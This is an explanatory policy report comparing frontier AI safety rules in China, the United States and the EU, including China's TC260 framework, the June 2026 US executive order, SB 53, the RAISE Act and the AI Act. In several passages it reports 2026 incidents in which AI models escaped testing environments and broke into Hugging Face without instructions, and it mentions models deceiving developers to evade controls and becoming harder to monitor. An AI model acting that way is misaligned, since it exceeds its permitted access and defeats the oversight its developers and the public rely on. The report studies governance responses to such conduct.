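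This kind of grading suits products better than research. A laboratory's strongest unreleased model may have no customers and no fixed use, so it could score low on two of the three factors at the stage when it is most likely to surprise its developers. American companies' safety frameworks usually start from what a model can do, whether or not anyone is using it.

Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, get more attention in 3.0 than any other new subject. The appendix on managing their risks takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, three times as many as the grading principles. The main text divides the risks into four kinds:

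- Identity and permissions: an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its credentials.
- Planning: an agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker redirects it.
- Tools: an agent relies on a plug-in or service that someone has tampered with.
- Memory: an agent stores false information, or leaks what it has stored.

Most of this is good security engineering, and much of it would be useful even if no model ever resisted control. TC260 goes further in the part on cyberattacks, describing an agent that forms an intention to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task. Something close to this happened in several of the 2026 incidents.

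The CAC and other departments had already issued a policy on agents in May. Under it, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The policy is a set of "implementation opinions", as the translation by the China newsletter Sinocism shows, although Reuters presents its provisions as requirements. In China, such opinions direct policy and usually have no penalties of their own. This policy is also meant to promote growth. Geopolitechs, another newsletter, concluded that the government wants agents deeply embedded in the economy and in public administration, including courts and the guidance of public opinion.

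### Which recommendations have become duties

Labelling is the clearest example. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Within the year, labelling standards from that plan were in force. But the CAC had published draft labelling rules in the same month as version 1.0, so the framework may have contributed little.

The test standard with the 31 risks is officially only recommended, but in practice chatbot companies have little choice about meeting it. Chinese national standards have the code GB if they are compulsory and GB/T if they are recommended. The test standard is a GB/T, unlike the main labelling standard, which is a GB. But a chatbot company needs the CAC to accept its filing, and the CAC expects it to meet the test standard.

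The advice on frontier risks was still voluntary when version 3.0 came out. Two related documents were also voluntary, an emergency response guide for generative AI services from September 2025 and a set of ethics and safety guidelines from May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led organisation, describes the guidelines as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

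Even so, companies can't safely ignore such advice. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising companies, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The regulator that guided the framework also decides whether a company's next chatbot may launch. Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies follow the guidance.

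A general AI law could make more of the guidance mandatory. In 2025 Concordia AI saw no rush to pass one. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. An October issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered drafts by legal experts, which do not commit the government to anything.

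### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

Sun's statement followed a speech by Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI should always remain under human control.

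In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo session in January, but he was discussing future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of their remarks, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place.

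Arcesati is unsure what Xi meant by control. Chinese officials have used the word to mean political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgement. Arcesati therefore thinks Xi may not have meant alignment.

The speech did at least influence the guidance. Two months later, TC260 put Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response into the principles of version 3.0 in nearly the same words. The repetition has some significance because in China, when a top leader uses a phrase, departments have permission to work on the subject and ask for money for it. However, officials can also copy a leader's phrases without changing what they do.

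### Two ways to read the record

Optimists think the government is becoming more serious about frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found substantial discussion of these risks even in version 1.0 of the framework. Sheehan and Singer think the growing technical detail may add substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk. They also argue that the framework is not a show for foreigners, since TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic event, one week before the United Nations General Assembly, and its members use the framework to plan Chinese standards.

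The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, goes furthest in arguing that China wants to coordinate on AI risks. Its memo collects statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures as evidence. The statements are real and matter to anyone who wants to negotiate with China, but they can't show how much they affect decisions. MIRI also had little reason to include discouraging statements, because it wrote the memo to encourage diplomacy.

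Sceptics think that party control and economic growth come first. China Media Project's evidence is mainly about content control, which dominates the tests. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) adds evidence about priorities inside the government. Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition. Lee's best example is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen feared that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest, and proposed strengthening party leadership without slowing development.

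Lee also cites the government's "AI+" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets give officials a strong incentive to get AI into use quickly. For companies, the most pressing danger is a violation involving politically sensitive content, which could put their business at risk. These pressures make it easy to put off work on preventing distant catastrophes.

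Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from Concordia AI, one of the optimists. Its *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, that gave loss of control over very advanced AI only "medium-low priority". The institute considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. That ranking predates the incidents of summer 2026 and may have changed since. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

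The optimists and the sceptics disagree largely because they look at different evidence. The optimists rely mostly on speeches and guidance, where attention to severe risks has clearly grown. The sceptics rely more on binding rules and on what officials reward, and they have the stronger case about what China requires. Lu wrote after Xi's speech that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models that companies build products on, and nothing in the filing rules contradicts that.

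But a government that wants control can also care about frontier safety. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control, so even a government concerned only with its own power has a reason to prevent it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

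China could also extend its existing approval system. TC260 could add questions about pathogens, or tests of whether a model resists shutdown, to its standard, and the CAC could expect every new public chatbot to pass them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. If the CAC began to reject filings because a model was too dangerous, that would be much better evidence that China takes safety seriously than another version of the framework.

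## What does the United States require of frontier developers?

No U.S. federal law requires companies to test frontier models before releasing them. The federal government relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and occasionally on an order to a single company. The binding rules on severe harm come from the states, mainly California and New York, and the White House has tried since 2025 to override state AI laws.

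California's law addresses mass casualties and loss of control, but it gives no one the power to stop a launch. China's regulator has that power over chatbots, though it mostly tests the content of their answers.

### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Executive orders direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke them. The order's text on GovInfo lists eight principles, the first of which is that AI "must be safe and secure", a goal it links to standardized evaluations. The order required developers of the largest models to test them for safety and share the results with the government.

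Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Three days later he signed his own order, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces. It made "global AI dominance" an aim of federal policy and revoked other AI policies as barriers to innovation. Most state bills on frontier models still use the compute threshold from Biden's order, 10^26 training operations.

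### The AI Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The administration set out its own strategy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarizes the plan. The plan opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". It recommends that agencies restrict AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

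The same plan includes much that safety researchers want, including research on controlling AI systems, more evaluations, and a leading role for the government in testing frontier models for national security risks. CSIS found few concrete details about how the administration would carry this out.

Federal law can override state law (preemption), but a president can't repeal a state's law by executive order. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, then dropped it. That December, Trump issued an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening the federal funding of states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published a short legislative framework, asking Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

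### How the June 2026 order came about

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back in April because of its hacking ability, led the White House to reconsider its approach. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", which sounded like mandatory approval.

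Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off that day. He didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to a newsletter (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to a summary by the law firm Taft (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

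### What happens to a model under the order

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a process with roughly five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
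2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on would count.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The purpose is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.
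5. The developer releases the model to the public when it likes.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a company planned to give its model to a few banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's access would start on 1 September at the earliest.

The order names the agencies that design the benchmarks but not the one that runs them on a submitted model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, thought the work might build on that of CAISI, the federal testing centre. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, whereas the order's definition of a covered model depends only on hacking ability. The order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

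The order also does not define a bad result. A high score brings a model into the scheme, and officials can share their findings with its developer, but the order gives no agency the power to delay or forbid a release. It rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If a developer ignored a warning, officials would have to persuade it or find a power in another law.

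The White House declared the detailed framework finished on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret more than five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to classify the hacking tests, since developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them. It is harder to see why the public can't know which companies take part.

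### Is the review voluntary only in name?

Yicai reports two cases in June in which the government got developers to limit access to frontier models. In the middle of the month, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive, which led the company to take Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline. CSIS describes the directive as a ban on access for people who aren't US citizens. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the users one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this a system of soft compliance. She thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

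These cases leave little doubt that the government can make a company comply. They are weaker evidence about whether companies must accept the review, because both came before officials had finished the framework and neither involved punishment for declining a review. Export controls are also a separate power that would exist without the framework. The review is therefore voluntary in law, but the events of June give developers a strong reason to agree to it.

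Developers of open-weight models also face less pressure. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that they would not test these models for now, even though a developer can't recall an open-weight model if a later test goes badly.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before that meeting to ask how it would assess models and why it had restricted Anthropic. They wanted clear, public rules instead of changing ad hoc instructions. Restricting models case by case under secret criteria is a problem for safety as well as fairness, because outsiders can't tell whether officials have stopped the most dangerous models.

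### "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

Trump did not ask for stricter rules after the summer's escapes and break-ins. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before a summit with Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump's Treasury secretary was proposing a channel with China for AI incidents that same week.

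Prosecution suits misuse better than loss of control. The June order told the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, and a prosecutor can charge a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank. But criminal hacking laws generally require intent, which would be hard to prove for the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models acted without instructions to attack the company. Civil law may cover such cases. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, and that the plaintiffs argue the models' autonomy is no defence.

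At the end of September, Trump and six companies announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised internal controls over their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with the authority to stop models from hacking, outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the deal "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

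A few days later he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed the first dates, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
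- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The accord therefore addresses what went wrong in the summer more directly than the June order does. But the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work, and the companies choose them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the audits.

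### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is using its legal powers to examine safety at the leading developers. It opened a probe in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the probe could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, Axios reported.

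The FTC has no frontier safety law to apply, so it relies on its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could use that power against a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have. It might also be able to act against one that publicly promises an audit and then skips it, which would give the September accord more legal force than its text provides. This approach risks encouraging companies to promise less.

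The White House has given mixed signals about the FTC's role. When Trump listed the bodies that would deal with abuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Days later he made the FTC's chairman one of the leaders of the new task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two main state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They resemble each other because New York's legislators rewrote much of theirs to match California's.

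| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, with redactions allowed | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
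| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In its framework, a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights. In California it must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for penalties.

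Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking the promises in its published framework. But the company writes those promises itself, so a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one. The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. China's maximum fine under its Cybersecurity Law is a similar amount.

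SB 53 also covers some work before release. Large developers must regularly send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. China's Interim Measures exempt such models altogether.

California's SB 53 narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report to the state. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI might have had to report it as the fourth kind, but that is debatable.

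It is also unclear how many companies these laws cover. CSIS used public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By those estimates, the laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. Developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so more models may exceed the threshold. Even so, a threshold that might miss some of the strongest models of 2026 is a poor way to define the frontier.

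### What the state bills share with foreign rules

CSIS compared nine documents to see whether governments are converging. Six were state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's failed SB 1047. The others were the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. The authors checked which duties each document contains, then compared whom and what it covers. Four measures recur in all nine:

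- The developer adopts a safety framework.
- It publishes the framework, at least in part.
- It assesses the risks of its models.
- It takes steps to reduce those risks.

The American bills and the European code differ much more in scope. All the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control. The European code also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

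Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required developers to use independent evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which CSIS described as recently approved. New York also dropped a proposed ban on releasing high-risk models. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

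The agreement is real, but it partly reflects what companies will accept. CSIS observes that the strictest bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law, and that many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in every process. Comparing the texts also doesn't show whether developers comply. CSIS cites ratings of developers' risk management by the organisation SaferAI, in which the best company scored 34%.

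### Has the federal government put speed before safety?

Supporters of federal policy argue that heavy rules would let China take the lead, and that the world is safer if the leading country tests its models and can prosecute abuse. In the June order, Trump credits American success partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the September meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves some questions open.

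They can also point out that the leading American developers have agreed to government testing before release, and that in June the administration restricted two companies' strongest models. China's regulator isn't known to have kept any model off the market for being too good at hacking.

Critics reply that the government tests only what companies let it test, and that it backs down when safety measures might cause delays. Their best evidence is Trump's handling of the June order. He postponed the security measure because he feared losing the lead, then signed a version that cut the review time by two-thirds. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions.

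Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that its executives had called for faster testing. The September accord relies heavily on companies' internal checks, and if the report is right, OpenAI's failed. CSIS notes that Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos, but no authority could have compelled it to, and another company might have decided differently. The June directive has since shown that the government can restrict a model if it finds a suitable power, but no law specifies when it must do so.

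The argument about competition is much stronger against some rules than others. A 90-day wait is a serious setback when rivals are only months behind. Having to publish a safety framework and report incidents is a light burden, particularly as the largest developers already do much of this. Fear of Chinese competition is a reason to keep reviews short, but a weak reason to override SB 53. Federal law lets companies decide whether to use any of the American lead for precautions.

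### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. The most detailed House proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft released on 4 June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would write existing federal programmes into law and override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

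Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block releases would be a bigger change than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and might be worth losing both laws. A three-year freeze in return for audits is a worse bargain, because states could not strengthen their laws if the audits proved weak.

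The companies disagree about what rules to ask for. Anthropic wants mandatory tests and wants the government to be able to block high-risk releases. It opposes a federal law that overrides state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. OpenAI wants one national standard, and hopes that similar laws in California, New York and Illinois will give Congress a text to adopt. Google has proposed a federally supervised, industry-backed body to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early limits on models themselves.

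By the end of September, talks had stalled. Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's proposals. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation, even though his White House had asked for a light version in March.

After the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Committee leaders will be able to summon executives and officials without Trump's consent. Passing a law will be harder, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.

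## What does the European Union require, and whom does it reach?

The European Union regulates frontier models through the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company offering a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers and make them withdraw a model, but by early December it had publicly done no more than ask questions.

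### Two sets of rules in one law

Most of the AI Act is about what people use AI for. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants or assessing borrowers. A simple program that sorts CVs can be high-risk even if it is far from the frontier.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models themselves, however customers use them. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations. Every developer of such a model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties do little to prevent severe harm. The frontier safety rules apply only to the subset of models that the Act classes as having "systemic risk".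 The Act does not apply to purely military AI.

### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the full duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

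The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its benchmark results, size and how many people and businesses use it. A formal alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt a designation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-authored the 2018 paper on how talk of an AI race can help create such a race.

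### The duties and the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would; assess and reduce their systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against theft and intrusion.

The Act states these duties in a few lines. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Its safety and security chapter describes roughly this procedure:

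1. The developer writes a safety framework, in which it defines levels of risk and says in advance which levels it will accept.
2. For each model, it examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with the levels in its framework.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and tests again, or holds the model back.
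5. It sends the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report explaining why the release is acceptable.

Each developer sets its own levels, so a lax company could write a weak framework, as it could in California. In the EU, however, the AI Office receives the developer's reasoning for each model and can challenge it.

Outside evaluation is controversial in Europe too, according to CSIS, and the AI Act doesn't require it. The Code does ask developers to use outside evaluators, unless their model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

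The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The break-in at Hugging Face, the most prominent incident of the year, would fit the five-day category. OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to the news site Euractiv. California, by contrast, said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in its own law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

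### Who signed the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign. A company that does not sign has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral AI, the leading French developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission said in 2026 that most developers of the most advanced models had signed the Code and were implementing it.

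xAI's choice is a reminder that a refusal may have nothing to do with severe harm, because the Code's other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The absence of Chinese companies is also weak evidence of neglect. Some of their models may fall below the threshold for the safety duties, and a company with little business in Europe has little to gain by signing. But it does mean that the AI Office probably knows much less about how those companies test their models.

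### What the AI Office has done

The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and the European Commission still calls these its first tool of choice. If talking fails, the AI Office can escalate:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can get access to the model and evaluate it.
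3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk.
4. It can have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The maximum fines in California and China are much smaller.

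The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests that week but did not name the recipients. The Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 companies.

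In October it emerged that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

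The Commission followed up with both companies in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, and no American regulator is known to have the same explicit mandate to ask them. But four months of enforcement had produced no public finding against anyone.

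### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a legal problem that could stop the investigation. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market, which lawyers argue puts testing out of the regulator's reach. Zhang makes the same argument and adds that a "provider" is also someone who places a model on the market.

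The exclusion fits OpenAI's unreleased research model well, but less so when a company tests a model it already sells. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to a few partners in June. It's debatable whether such a limited release would count as placing it on the European market.

The Commission can argue that the Act covers models before their release. Developers must notify it while a model is still in development, and its guidelines say that they must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, starting with the first large training run. This argument works for a model that later goes on sale in Europe, but a model that is never released may escape the Act entirely, even if it is the company's most dangerous. China's Interim Measures have a similar gap.

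### Is Europe retreating?

The main evidence for a retreat is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to cut costs for business. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and the EU adopted it in 2026. The part on AI delayed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

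That is a step back for people whose job applications or loans depend on AI. A practical reason for it was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were unlikely to be ready before late 2026. National governments and the European Parliament also used the amendments to tighten the law on one point, adding a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

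The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for frontier models. They had been in force since August 2025, and the Commission got its enforcement powers on the date set in the original law. So far, there is little support for the charge that the EU has retreated on frontier safety. The charge would become more convincing if the Commission never moved beyond requests for information, or if another amendment weakened the chapter on general-purpose models. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, urged them to follow up the requests with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

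### What the compute thresholds catch and miss

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's 10^26. A common estimate of a model's training computation is 6 times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. The table applies this formula to two models whose developers published the figures. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the formula uses 37 billion.

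| Model | Calculation | Operations | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

DeepSeek-V3 was the basis for DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and coding in January 2025. DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below even the lower European threshold by a factor of three.

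The problem now also affects the leading American companies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) reported in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that an Anthropic employee had clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there guessed that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's strongest models, were above 10^26.

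If that guess is right, California's law still applies to Anthropic as a developer, but the company doesn't have to publish a report on each of its smaller models. Most of those models probably exceed 10^25 and so fall under the European rules, although Kaplan's statement isn't enough to confirm that.

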